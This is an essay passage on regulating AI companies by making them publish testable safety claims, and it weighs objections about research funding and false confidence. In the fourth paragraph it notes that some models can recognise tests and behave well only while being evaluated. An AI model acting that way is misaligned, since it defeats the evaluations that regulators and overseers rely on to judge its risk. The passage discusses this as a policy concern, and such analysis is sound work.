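A lawmaker may not need to know which agenda is best to regulate AI companies. The law could require a company to publish its claims about a model's safety and let outsiders test them. The company would also have to state in advance which results would disprove a claim and what it would do in that case. One company might claim that its model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, and another that its model cannot send data out of a secure system. The first could rely on training and the second on a proof, but testers could try to disprove both claims.

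Some companies already do part of this. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Some frameworks include "if-then" commitments, such as adding safeguards if a model passes a threshold in a test of dangerous abilities. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but a few governments have begun to require some of them. For example, a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a framework.

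Whoever writes these rules still has to choose which dangers the claims must cover. The rules may also favour agendas whose results are easy to measure. If a company has to pass outside tests, it will spend its safety budget on work that helps it pass, such as training and evaluations. It will have little reason to fund agent foundations, which might produce nothing testable for ten years.

Theorists can add that lawmakers may gain false confidence when a model passes the tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Since some models can recognise tests, a company could meet every requirement with a model that behaves well only during testing.

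The objection about research money seems right, but companies prefer measurable work even without such a law, and governments can fund agendas that the rules neglect. The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. A law could require companies to say what their tests cannot establish, but lawmakers would then have to decide what happens when the tests leave something important unestablished.

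Suppose a company admits that no test can show whether its next model will stay under human control. If the law allows the release unless someone shows the model is dangerous, the company can keep using its current training methods. If the law forbids the release until the company shows the model is safe, agendas aimed at guarantees become much more valuable, and the company may have to stop if none of them works. Published claims and outside tests can't settle which rule to adopt, so lawmakers have to decide how much risk to accept while the experts still disagree.
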